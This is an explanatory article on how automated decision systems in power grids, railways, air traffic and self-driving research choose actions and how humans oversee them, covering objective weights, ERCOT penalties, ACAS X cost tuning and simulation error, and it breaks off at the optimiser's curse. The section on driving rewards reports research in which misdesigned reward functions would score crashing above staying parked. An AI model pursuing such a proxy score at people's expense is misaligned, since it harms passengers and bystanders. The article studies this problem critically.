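# Automated decision systems in real-time operations: how they choose actions, and how people oversee them

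## What do these systems do, and what does oversight of them mean?

A decision system is software that compares possible actions and then recommends one or carries it out. Power-grid control rooms, railway traffic centres, robotaxi fleets and trading desks use such systems, and researchers are testing them for air traffic control. In all these settings, the process continues while people decide what to do. For example, trains keep approaching junctions and aircraft stay in the air. The operator, the person on duty who runs the process and receives the recommendations, often has minutes to choose among more options than anyone could work through by hand. Some of the most consequential decision systems in service use conventional mathematical optimisation rather than machine learning.

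Human oversight means watching such a system and stepping in to prevent harm. The overseer's tasks depend on the stage at which they join the decision.

### The decision cycle

A typical decision system repeats five steps. It estimates the current state of the process, generates candidate actions, simulates the outcome of each, scores the outcomes, and recommends or executes the action with the best score.

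In an invented example, a transmission line on a regional grid will overload in 15 minutes. An overloaded line heats up until protective equipment disconnects it, and its power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may also overload. If the overloads keep spreading, a power cut will leave 200 megawatt-hours (MWh) of demand unserved. There are three options.

| Action | Cost | Chance of the power cut | Expected unserved energy |
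|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a gas plant to change its output | €40,000 | 0% | 0 MWh |
| Switch a substation | €1,000 | 1% | 2 MWh |
| Wait | €0 | 5% | 10 MWh |

The last column multiplies the chance of the cut by 200 MWh. Switching a substation means regrouping the lines that meet there so power takes other routes. The prices are made up, but their order is realistic. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that switching relies on remotely controlled circuit breakers that grids already have, many of which can operate tens of thousands of times, whereas changing what power plants produce often costs a great deal. Even cases this small are hard to decide. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes an operator who starts work at 7:00 and sees two possible incidents in the forecast. One has three possible remedies. The other has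 a single preventive action, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to take it.

The cycle begins with an estimate because meter readings arrive late and are sometimes wrong. Software computes the flows and voltages that best fit the readings. PJM, the company that runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, does this every minute, according to *EMS* (Shah, 2024), a briefing by one of its engineers. The estimate must also allow for plants whose output is already changing. A companion briefing, *Education* (Shah, 2024), gives the example of a plant that is producing 60 megawatts (MW), can change its output by 2 MW a minute and has instructions to reach 70 MW. The software assumes that the plant will reach 70 MW in five minutes and sets a target of 80 MW for five minutes after that.

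Generating candidates is very hard on a real network because there are so many possible actions. At a single substation, ten lines and generators can be distributed between two busbars (the metal bars that join them) in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) built a controller that shortlists actions for a simulated grid of 118 nodes. The shortlist draws on a library of substation settings that relieved stress in earlier simulations. It also includes at most three line disconnections that a quick linear approximation ranks as promising, along with changes to generators, batteries and renewable output. The controller then runs a slower, more accurate calculation on the shortlist only.

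The simulator does that calculation, using a model to predict what follows from an action. Engineers call it a digital twin when it runs on live data. Each simulated course of events is called a scenario. In the invented case, a simulator might run 1,000 scenarios that differ in weather, demand and equipment failures. The power cut happens in 50 of them if the operator waits, in 10 if the operator switches the substation, and in none if the operator uses the gas plant. Many working systems test far fewer scenarios. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller tries every action against a single forecast that includes no random failures, although the benchmark it is tested on disconnects lines at random.

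An objective function then turns each predicted outcome into one number. The controller's version, where lower is better, reads in words:

score = worst congestion in the next 10 minutes + γ₁ × share of renewable output discarded + γ₂ × cost-weighted changes to generators

The last term counts only while the network is uncongested. Congestion depends on each line's loading ρ, which is its current divided by its thermal limit. A line below the limit subtracts (1 − ρ)², so spare capacity improves the score. A line above it adds λ(ρ − 1)², where λ is a very large number, and this penalty grows as the line nears automatic disconnection. At 90% loading a line contributes −0.01, and at 110% it contributes at least 0.01λ. People choose γ₁, γ₂ and λ, and their choices can change the ranking. Other limits are constraints that an action must meet whatever its score. For example, the controller may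 reconfigure at most one substation per region at a time.

The system then recommends or executes the chosen action, and the cycle starts again. Time also limits the choice. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) describe a "last time to decide" for every action, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. A gas plant takes longer to ramp than a breaker takes to open, so in the invented case the expensive, safe option stops being available first.

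### Ways of choosing an action

Mathematical optimisation expresses a decision as a formula with constraints, and a solver finds the best values without trying candidates one at a time. Grid dispatch, the regular setting of power plants' output, is the standard example. The simplest version minimises Σ cᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the output of plant i and cᵢ is its price per unit. Total output must equal demand, the flow on every line must stay within its limit, and each pᵢ must be within the range the plant can reach in time. If the problem is convex, meaning roughly that it has no false minima in which a solver could get stuck, the solution is guaranteed to score at least as well as any permitted alternative. Yes-or-no choices such as switching break the convexity. The guarantee also applies only to the formula, and many dispatch formulas simplify the grid to stay fast, treating power flow as linear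 and ignoring voltage variation and losses.

Re-planning repeatedly over a short horizon gives up the guarantee in exchange for a more faithful simulation. One family of such methods is called model predictive control, and the variant that simulates candidate actions one by one is called rollout. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller simulates taking each action once and then doing nothing for the rest of a 10-minute window. It applies the best action and repeats the process five minutes later with fresh measurements, so forecast errors have little time to build up. It cannot account for anything beyond the window, so the designers had to add separate rules to prepare for scheduled outages. Without any learned component, the controller kept the grid running to the end in 189 of 208 runs in the final test. Part of its strategy would not carry over to a real grid. It deliberately leaves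 certain lines disconnected because a benchmark rule cancels a simulated attack on any region where such a line is already out.

Learned policies require most of their computation during training, before they are used. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts itself over many attempts to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a function from the observed state to an action, which takes very little time to evaluate in the control room. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents an assistant that produces recommendations in under a second for a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. It lacks the solver's guarantee, and its competence depends on what the simulator contained during training. Some systems combine methods. AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed for board games,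 combines a learned policy with a search through simulated futures, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues use a convex optimisation to propose some of the candidates that their rollout then tests.

### Which systems advise and which execute

The clearest example of an executing system in 2026 is in Texas, where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its dispatch software "automatically selects" the resources that serve that load (ERCOT, 2025). Every five minutes, the software sends power plants new output targets. According to ERCOT (2026), this matches generation with demand and manages congestion at least cost. Since December 2025, the same calculation has also assigned reserves, the capacity that plants hold back for emergencies, which ERCOT previously fixed a day ahead. ESIG (2026), an industry association for grid engineers, explains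 that a single objective function now determines whether each available megawatt is worth more as energy or as reserve.

ERCOT gave the new version this authority in stages. During July and August 2025, the software ran in open loop, computing instructions that no one had to follow. ERCOT then planned closed-loop tests of two to four hours, in which plants would follow the software's signals (ERCOT, 2025). In *Real-Time Co-Optimization Implementation Update*, Parakkuth (2025) reported that two of these tests succeeded before the launch.

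PJM uses the same kind of optimisation, but a dispatcher must approve the results before they go to the power plants. PJM (2020) told its regulator that approval "requires manual action by the PJM dispatcher", and by Shah's account that was still the routine in January 2024. Every five minutes the software solves for conditions ten minutes ahead. Each solution takes about a minute and a half to compute and 20 to 30 seconds to appear on screen. The dispatcher reviews it for 2 to 2.5 minutes and approves it in about 3 seconds, and the new targets go out roughly 10 seconds later. In an older description, PJM (2018), the dispatcher compares a low, a base and a high solution and checks that they are reasonable. Because of these steps, 10 to 15 minutes can pass after a plant fails before the dispatch reflects it. Meanwhile, a simpler control program, automatic generation control, runs every two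 seconds without human approval, so one control room can contain both a system that advises and one that executes.

Tools that suggest changes to the network, rather than to the output of plants, have less authority. GridOptions is one of the first AI-based decision aids in a transmission company's control room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that it offers several plans for managing congestion up to 24 hours ahead and compares their advantages and drawbacks. The operator chooses a plan and carries it out.

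Railways have used software support for longer. The Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System monitors traffic and offers routing options, and Deutsche Bahn has an automatic dispatching assistant. Traditional systems like these rely heavily on operations research, the older discipline of mathematical planning. Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that in 2025 human dispatchers still did most rescheduling, with support from such systems. Railway companies are exploring software that would detect a disruption, re-plan the trains and carry out the new plan by itself, according to Mussi and colleagues.

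The gap between research and daily practice is wider in air traffic control. Supervisors divide the airspace into sectors and regroup them as traffic changes. Mussi and colleagues found that supervisors have no integrated tool for this and work from information scattered across several platforms. Programs that act as controllers are at the testing stage. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) covers trials in which people take part.

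In these examples, then, the systems with authority to execute their decisions use conventional optimisation rather than machine learning. ERCOT shows the same division within a single company. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists machine-learning models that forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible consumers, and a tool under development that detects suspicious prices. It lists real-time optimisation only as a potential use.

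### Who acts: three modes and two loops

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, distinguishes three ways to divide work between people and AI: full human control, human–AI co-learning and full AI-based control (CORDIS, *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, the project's official report). Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who belong to the project, explain what each involves.

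Under full human control, software may gather information, combine it and even select a decision, but only the operator carries it out. GridOptions works this way. In joint work, the person and the software can each observe, decide and act on their own, which requires constant communication about who is doing what. In autonomous operation, the software performs whole functions. The operator directs these functions towards a larger task and ideally never has to intervene in their details. If a function fails, control must drop to a lower level of automation, where a person can act in detail.

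The first label, "full human control", suggests more control than its definition requires. It applies even to an operator who receives one finished recommendation and presses a button, however little of the thinking they did.

Engineers and regulators more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the system executes nothing until a person approves it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes an arrangement in which software supplies analysis and solutions while people keep the final decision. Mussi and colleagues call a version of this for air traffic "management by consent". PJM's five-minute dispatch also has a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system executes by itself while a person watches and can intervene. ERCOT's dispatch fits that description, since its operators can still act manually; ERCOT listed a reduction in manual actions,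 not an end to them, among the benefits of the new software.

Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop also determines what happens if the operator does nothing. Suppose the system in the invented case ranks switching the substation first, but the operator spends the 15 minutes on another alarm. With a human in the loop, this has the same effect as choosing to wait, and the chance of a power cut is 5%. With a human on the loop, the system switches the substation, and the chance is 1%. If switching the substation were a mistake, however, the operator's inaction would prevent it with a human in the loop but allow it with a human on the loop.

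### What counts as oversight

Approving recommendations is only part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Although written for AI, the definition does not depend on machine learning and applies equally well to a conventional optimiser.

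The most important parts of this definition are the word "deliberate" and the test of harm. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the task to particular people and trained them for it, so a person who happens to be in the room does not count. Because the test is harm, a dispatcher who approves every case without ever preventing a bad one has followed a procedure but has not provided effective oversight.

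Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a separate loop around the system's decision cycle, in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. Monitoring fails if the relevant signs are missing or late, or if the overseer overlooks or misreads them. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and an available action that still helps. Success also comes in degrees. The least demanding is a handover, in which a person takes over once the system has failed or reached its limits. Detecting errors in a system that appears to be working is harder, and the hardest task is to override the system when it is wrong but not when it is right.

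The work falls into at least three layers, which Gaube and colleagues illustrate with air traffic control. In the real-time layer, controllers and their supervisors watch trajectory predictions and conflict warnings. They can accept a recommendation, modify it, override it, check it with a pilot, or switch off a function that isn't working properly. Shah's *Education* briefing gives an example of the same layer from the power grid. A solar farm that has declared a maximum of 100 MW is producing only 50. The software orders it up to 100 to relieve an overloaded line and treats the problem as solved, but the extra 50 MW never arrive, so the dispatcher has to manually order another plant to change its output.

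In the systemic layer, experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers work over days or months. They study logs of accepted and rejected recommendations, replay incidents, and retrain or redesign the system. By comparing several hundred predictions with what happened, they can find errors that no single case would reveal, such as a simulator giving a 1% chance of a power cut when the real chance is 3%. People in the compliance layer, such as auditors and safety officers, check that the organisation meets regulations and its own rules, and they can demand evidence, order corrections or suspend a system. The layers consist of roles, and one person may hold several. For example, a controller who overrides a recommendation and then reports the pattern behind it has worked in two layers.

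In-the-loop and on-the-loop control describe only the real-time layer. They don't show how strong systemic oversight is, since it can be strong when a system acts too fast for anyone to approve its choices and absent when a person must approve every one. Gaube and colleagues tried out their scheme by filling in a template for air traffic control, hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed that two designated overseers might each have left the job to the other. They did not measure whether organisations that adopt the scheme have fewer accidents. They warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it.

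## Who decides what the system should trade off, and how?

An operator may reject a recommendation because the prediction behind it looks wrong, or because they accept the prediction but disagree with the system's priorities. Those priorities are set by numbers in the objective function, and someone usually chose those numbers long before the operator's shift began.

In the invented case of the overloaded line, a single number settles the matter. Money and unserved energy come in different units, so the system needs a price for each megawatt-hour that customers want and do not get. Grid engineers call this price the value of lost load. Suppose it is €10,000 per MWh. The expected cost of each action is then:

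- gas plant: €40,000 + 0 × €10,000 = €40,000
- switching the substation: €1,000 + 2 × €10,000 = €21,000
- waiting: €0 + 10 × €10,000 = €100,000

Switching wins. At a price of v, switching costs 1,000 + 2v, while the gas plant costs 40,000 whatever v is, so the two tie at v = 19,500. Above €19,500 per MWh the gas plant wins, and waiting wins only below €125. The line, the weather and the forecast are the same throughout. An engineer who enters 20,000 instead of 10,000 has in effect ordered the gas plant for every future incident of this kind. (The calculation treats the 2 MWh as exact, although it comes from a limited number of simulations.)

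### Ways to combine goals

The calculation above is a weighted sum, which multiplies the result on each goal by a weight and adds the products. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) describes it as the most common approach in robot planning. A weighted sum is easy to compute, and anyone can read the weights as exchange rates between goals. It also implies that a large enough gain on one goal makes up for any loss on another.

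A hard constraint stops the system from accepting more risk to save money. If the chance of a power cut must not exceed 0.5%, the system rules out switching and waiting and uses the gas plant, whatever it costs. One drawback is that the constraint accepts an action with a 0.49% chance of a power cut but rejects one with a 0.51% chance, though the risks are nearly the same. Another is that if every action exceeds the limit, the solver finds no solution, probably in the middle of an emergency. Designers therefore often replace the constraint with a penalty, so that the system may exceed the limit but an action that does so scores worse. Somebody then has to choose the size of the penalty, as with the other weights.

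Under a strict order of priority, the system compares actions on the most important goal and looks at the next goal only to break a tie. With unserved energy ranked first, the system would choose the gas plant over switching even if the plant cost €40 million and switching had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a power cut. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' grid controller comes close to this because it gives overloads a very large weight.

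The system's designers can also leave the trade-off to the operator. An action is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another, and the set of all such actions is the Pareto front. All three actions in the invented case are on the front because each is cheaper or safer than either of the others. A system can show the operator the front and let them choose. The operator then makes the trade-off with the actual case in view, but this takes part of the available time. GridOptions, the congestion-planning aid, uses a similar approach.

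### Compromises that a weighted sum never picks

Suppose the gas plant can also make a smaller change for €25,000, which leaves a 0.5% chance of the power cut and therefore 1 MWh of expected unserved energy. The last three columns show the total at three values of lost load.

| Action | Cost | Expected unserved energy | €10,000/MWh | €19,500/MWh | €30,000/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full change at the gas plant | €40,000 | 0 MWh | €40,000 | **€40,000** | **€40,000** |
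| Smaller change at the gas plant | €25,000 | 1 MWh | €35,000 | €44,500 | €55,000 |
| Switch the substation | €1,000 | 2 MWh | **€21,000** | **€40,000** | €61,000 |
| Wait | €0 | 10 MWh | €100,000 | €195,000 | €300,000 |

The smaller change is on the Pareto front, since every safer option costs more and every cheaper one is riskier. However, it never has the lowest total cost, because it beats switching only if the value of lost load is above €24,000 and beats the full change only if that value is below €15,000.

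Plotting each action as a point, with cost on one axis and unserved energy on the other, shows why. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and finding the best score means sliding that line towards zero until it touches only the last point. If the front has a dent, that last point always lies to one side of it, so the weighted sum never picks an action inside the dent. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a statistics paper in which the same problem arises, explains that straight lines cannot be tangent to the dented parts of the front. Das and Dennis described the limit in 1997, according to *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (2023).

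Other scoring rules can select actions in the dent. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the Chebyshev rule, which measures how far an action falls short of an ideal on each goal, weights the shortfalls, and counts only the largest. If the ideal is zero cost and zero unserved energy, and €25,000 or 1 MWh counts as one unit of shortfall, the smaller change scores 1, the full change 1.6, switching 2 and waiting 10. The rule selects the smaller change because it has the lowest score. A hard limit of 0.5% on the chance of a power cut would also select it, as the cheapest action that meets the limit.

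The Chebyshev rule still needs weights, and each set of weights yields a single answer. To find the whole Pareto front, a planner would normally have to rerun its search many times with new weights. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) avoids this for robot motion by running a single search that keeps every path that no other path beats.

Whether the missed compromise is a real loss depends on what people value. If a megawatt-hour is worth the same fixed amount in every case, the smaller change is a poor choice whatever that amount is, and the weighted sum correctly rejects it. The weighted sum is the wrong rule for people if how much they value a megawatt-hour depends on the level of risk, as with a dispatcher who can tolerate a 0.5% risk but finds 1% unacceptable.

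### Penalties in the Texas power market

ERCOT's dispatch software applies a penalty for exceeding a power line's limit. The penalty is the highest shadow price allowed, where a shadow price is the extra cost of tightening a limit by one unit. ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) gives the penalty values in force from 5 December 2025.

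| Limit | Penalty per MW |
|---|---|
| Overload or voltage problem on the network as it stands | $5,251 |
| Overload that would follow one equipment failure, above 200 kV | $4,500 |
| The same, 100 to 200 kV | $3,500 |
| The same, below 100 kV | $2,800 |

ERCOT's *Protocol Library* lists a further revision of the document from 1 December 2026, so current values may differ.

The effect of the $4,500 penalty depends on where the power plants are. Suppose that moving 1 MW of output from one plant to another takes only 0.02 MW off the overloaded line. Relieving the line by 1 MW then requires moving 50 MW, and the software will do so only if the second plant's power costs at most $90 per MWh more than the first's (4,500 ÷ 50). If the same 1 MW move took 0.6 MW off the line, the software would accept a difference of up to $2,700 per MWh. If the difference is above the limit, the software leaves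 the line overloaded and the penalty stops rising. ERCOT's staff can then reconfigure the network, start more plants, override the plants' dispatch limits or plan to cut off some customers.

A much higher penalty would keep more lines within their limits, but the penalties also feed into local electricity prices. In ERCOT's example, a plant may ask for up to $2,000 per MWh in real time. To call on a plant asking that much when it has only the 2% effect described above, the software would need a penalty of $100,000. If the line stayed overloaded, congestion on that one line could then add $50,000 per MWh to the price in places that strongly affect it. With the $5,251 penalty, the same places would pay an extra $2,625.50. ERCOT concedes that no set of penalties can meet its reliability and efficiency goals and also keep every local price below the value of lost load in all circumstances. The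 penalties are therefore a compromise between strained equipment and high bills, not estimates of the damage an overload does.

A penalty's effect can change even when its value doesn't. ERCOT's April 2025 version has the same four penalties, but at that time plants could ask for up to $5,000 per MWh. Suppose each megawatt shifted to a plant relieves a high-voltage line by 0.5 MW and replaces power that costs nothing. The $4,500 penalty then justifies paying the plant up to $2,250 per MWh. That is enough for any offer under the new limit, but not for the highest offers allowed in April 2025.

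The Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, must approve both the method and the values. Much also depends on when a penalty applies, which the industry negotiates in committee. A line can enter the calculation several times, once for each equipment failure that would overload it, and each entry can raise local prices. The Lower Colorado River Authority, a power supplier, argued that this multiplies the cost to consumers for no benefit, and proposed counting only the worst case. ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026) records that ERCOT wanted the rule to read "should" rather than "will", to keep its operators' flexibility. Another commenter, HEN, objected to dropping any limit that the software could meet. The committee first discussed the proposal in October 2025, recommended an amended version unanimously in June 2026 and forwarded it in July. The proposed text leaves the penalty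 values unchanged and still needs the commission's approval.

Reserves involve similar choices. Since December 2025, according to ESS News' *What to know about ERCOT’s new RTC+B program*, the optimisation has included demand curves for reserves, which determine how much the software will pay for spare capacity as it becomes scarce. Drake's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (2026) lists the shapes of these curves and the price caps among the matters that ERCOT will review with market participants. When ERCOT had to cut off customers, the price of reserves used to follow the top of the demand curve, which was at most $5,000 per megawatt per hour. Grid Monitor's *12/10/2025 PRS Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that another rule change had allowed the curve to go higher, and that a correction would tie the price to the value of lost load instead.

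### What an alert costs in ACAS X

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its successor, ACAS X, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, looks up its advice in a precomputed table once a second and does not use machine learning. To build the table, engineers give a computer a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a penalty for each undesirable event. The computer works backwards from the moment of possible collision to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

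*Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) lists the costs used in a research version. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The last column shows the cost of a near mid-air collision divided by the cost of each other event.

| Event | Cost | Number that equals one near-collision |
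|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 | 1 |
| Telling the pilot to climb or descend faster | 0.009 | 111 |
| Reversing the instruction | 0.008 | 125 |
| Issuing an alert | 0.0025 | 400 |

If the other penalties are set aside, an alert is worth issuing when it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than 0.25 percentage points. Alerts carry a penalty because each one may pull an aircraft off its path, which adds to the work of pilots and controllers and can create a conflict with a third aircraft. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports from US radar data that more than 80% of the older system's alerts occur during normal operations.

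During flight, the system adds further penalties that the engineers listed in a separate table. Some are infinite, so they act as hard constraints. For example, the system may not issue any instruction when the aircraft is below about 1,000 feet. When two equipped aircraft meet, one has priority, and an infinite penalty stops the other from choosing a conflicting direction.

Asmar and Kochenderfer chose the costs, including the 0.0025, "after several iterations of tuning" rather than by estimating what a quiet cockpit is worth in lives. Holland and colleagues describe how such tuning worked over nine rounds in fifteen months. In each round, the team simulated the new version and the old system on the same encounters. Experts listed where the new version fell short and ranked the changes they wanted, and engineers or an automated search then adjusted the costs. The first three rounds produced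 fewer alerts overall but more of the disruptive kind that make a pilot climb or descend. The team then raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that grows with the difference between the instruction and what the aircraft is already doing.

By the ninth round, the simulated risk of a near-collision was 59% lower than with the old system, and there were 28% fewer disruptive alerts. Total alerts fell by 50% according to the paper's results section, but 59% according to its abstract. The team had required the new system to match or beat the old one on every measure, so the value judgements lay mostly in choosing the measures and targets. The team then adjusted the costs to meet those targets. Targets can also miss problems. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that an earlier version gave 38% more alerts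 than the old system during approaches to parallel runways, which the model had not represented explicitly.

### Scores that prefer a crash

Without targets of that kind, a plausible formula can imply priorities that its designers would never defend. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on driving software trained by reinforcement learning. The reward function, which serves as the objective function here, awards points for progress and subtracts them for collisions and other faults. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the publications closely, and nine gave enough detail for a calculation.

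They first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher score to the car that crashed.

A finer test asks how often a car may crash before the function prefers to leave it parked. Take an invented function that gives 0 points for staying parked, 10 for a successful 10 km trip and −90 for a crash halfway. Nine successful trips earn 90 points and one crash loses them, so the function is indifferent between parking and driving at one crash in ten trips, or one every 95 km. It would approve of any car that crashes less often than that. To demand a million kilometres between crashes, a crash would have to cost about a million points. In general, the break-even probability of success p satisfies

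score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Knox and colleagues compared the break-even rates with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the United States. Even the strictest of the nine functions allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. All nine came from research publications, so the result does not show how any commercial robotaxi system weights crashes.

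A large crash penalty can make it hard for software to learn to drive. A beginner crashes constantly, and if each crash loses a million points, the program may score best by never moving. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reject keeping the penalty low as a solution, because that describes the wrong task. Designers can instead start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

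The teams' methods help to explain the results. All eight teams that described their process had tuned the rewards by trial and error until the software drove acceptably. At least 13 of the 19 publications also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, instead of rewarding good outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The ACAS X team also tuned its system repeatedly, but it had explicit measures of risk and checked each version against an existing system on millions of simulated encounters. Knox and colleagues found no rigorous method for judging how well a driving reward matches the interests of the people it affects.

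### Who should set the weights?

Engineers have the strongest practical claim to setting the weights, because the effect of each weight depends on the other weights and the model. In the early rounds of ACAS X, for example, fewer alerts meant more disruptive ones, which somebody without access to the simulations could not have foreseen. But being able to predict a weight's effects does not give anyone the authority to decide how much risk passengers should bear.

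Operators know cases that the designers never considered, and they have to work with the results. ERCOT's preference for "should" over "will" reflects that position. But if each shift applies its own weights, customers get different protection depending on who is on duty. Regulators can impose one standard and answer for it in public, but they act slowly, and they can approve a table of penalties without controlling every rule for its use.

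The people who bear the consequences are the hardest to include. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues count passengers, manufacturers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and the wider public among those affected, and they expect the right balance to differ between regions. Few of these people could say whether the penalty for an alert should be 0.0025 or 0.005, but most could say which of two journeys is worse. Knox and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to test a formula. Software can also learn the weights from comparisons or from examples of human driving. People still need to use judgement, because there is no apparent way to check the learned formula without already knowing the right one.

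These claims conflict less if the groups decide different things. Regulators and the people affected can set limits on outcomes, such as the highest acceptable crash rate or the longest acceptable power cut. Engineers can then look for weights that meet those limits, and operators can report cases where the weights give absurd results. The ACAS X work followed roughly this order, although experts set the targets and passengers had no direct part.

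### Should lives and fairness have a price?

Expressing every goal in money would make the weights explicit. Knox and colleagues explore this for driving and find it more practical than they had expected, because governments already price small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020, which means that removing a one-in-a-million risk of death for one person justifies spending $11.60. It is not an estimate of what a particular person's life is worth.

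Prices of this kind usually start from what people would pay, and rich people can pay more. A value of lost load that varied by district on that basis would send the power cuts to the poorest areas. A single value for everyone avoids this, but the weighted sum still does not show who loses power. If a grid has to leave 200 MWh unserved, the sum is the same whether the cuts rotate among districts or fall on one district every time. Texas addresses this with a regulation, *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch*, whose 2024 text requires ERCOT to direct emergency power cuts in a "non-discriminatory" way and puts no price on departures from that requirement.

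Supporters of explicit prices reply that a price exists even if nobody states it. Leaving a goal out of the formula gives it a price of zero, because the omission "implicitly expresses indifference" to the goal, a phrase Knox and colleagues take from earlier work on AI safety. People's decisions also imply prices. In the invented case, an operator who knows the figures and switches the substation has valued lost energy at between €125 and €19,500 per MWh, even if they never thought about its price. Even an absolute rule has a cost, called its shadow price, which an optimiser can calculate.

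The reply is sound, but a shadow price only measures what a rule costs on one occasion, and nobody is committed to dropping the rule when that cost rises. A penalty sets the cost above which the rule is dropped. ERCOT's software, for example, stops relieving a high-voltage line once doing so would cost more than $4,500 per MW. Someone who objects to pricing fairness or lives can accept every calculation of implied cost and still deny that the protection should be dropped above some figure, or that the designers of a dispatch system are entitled to choose that figure.

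Calculating implied prices is useful on either view because it exposes inconsistency. Suppose one control room shift waited and another paid for the gas plant, though both had the same forecast and options. The first shift valued a lost megawatt-hour at less than €125 and the second at more than €19,500, over 150 times as much.

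## Why can the option with the best score be the wrong one?

Even when everyone agrees on the priorities, the action with the best score may not be the best action, because every score is an estimate with some error. Choosing the best score also tends to select an option whose error makes it look better than it is. These problems come from the comparison itself, so they would remain even if the data were fully up to date and no other automated system reacted to the choice.

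### Too few simulations

In the overloaded-line example, suppose the 1% risk of switching the substation comes from 200 simulations, two of which ended in a power cut. The 95% confidence interval is then about 0.1% to 3.6%, which roughly means that any true risk in that range could plausibly have produced two power cuts. At the earlier price of €10,000 per MWh of unserved energy, switching costs €1,000 + €2,000,000 × p, where p is the chance of the power cut. This equals the gas plant's cost of €40,000 when p is 1.95%. Because that value is well inside the interval, 200 simulations are too few to tell which action is cheaper.

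The runs do rule out waiting. Ten power cuts in 200 runs give an interval of 2.4% to 9.0%, and even at 2.4% waiting would cost about €48,000. The system can therefore use its remaining computing time on the other two actions. *Simulation optimization* (2017), a review, describes ranking and selection, a group of methods for finding the smallest number of runs that gives a required probability of picking the best option. If 1,000 runs of switching produced ten power cuts, its interval would narrow to between 0.5% and 1.8%, with the upper end just below the tie. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs.

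The gas plant's risk of zero may also be an estimate. The risk is zero if the plant's new output makes an overload physically impossible, but if the figure only means that none of 200 simulations ended in a power cut, the true risk could be as high as 1.8%.

Using the same random draws for every option makes each run more informative. If the system tests one action on 200 calm evenings and another on 200 stormy ones, the weather may decide the winner. Testing both on the same 200 evenings removes much of that luck from the difference between them:

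variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose the costs of two actions each vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of €20,000, and have a correlation of 0.9 because bad weather raises both. After 200 runs with separate draws, the estimated difference has a standard error of €2,000. With shared draws it is about €630, and separate draws would need 2,000 runs to match that. Sharing draws adds almost no computing time. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) notes that the only way to measure the gain in precision is to repeat the simulations without the technique. Sharing draws makes the comparison less precise if the conditions that lower one action's cost raise the other's, and it cannot correct errors in the simulator.

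If time runs out first, the system can present switching and the gas plant as a near-tie instead of ranking them first and second. The screen would show €40,000 for the gas plant and a range of about €3,000 to €72,000 for switching. The operator could then decide on other grounds, such as which action is easier to reverse. Making that decision takes some of the operator's limited time, and a system that acts by itself needs a tie-breaking rule in advance. One action could still turn out better than the other, even when the evidence shows a near-tie.

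### The optimiser's curse

An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even when a system's estimates are unbiased, it will usually be too optimistic about the option it picks.

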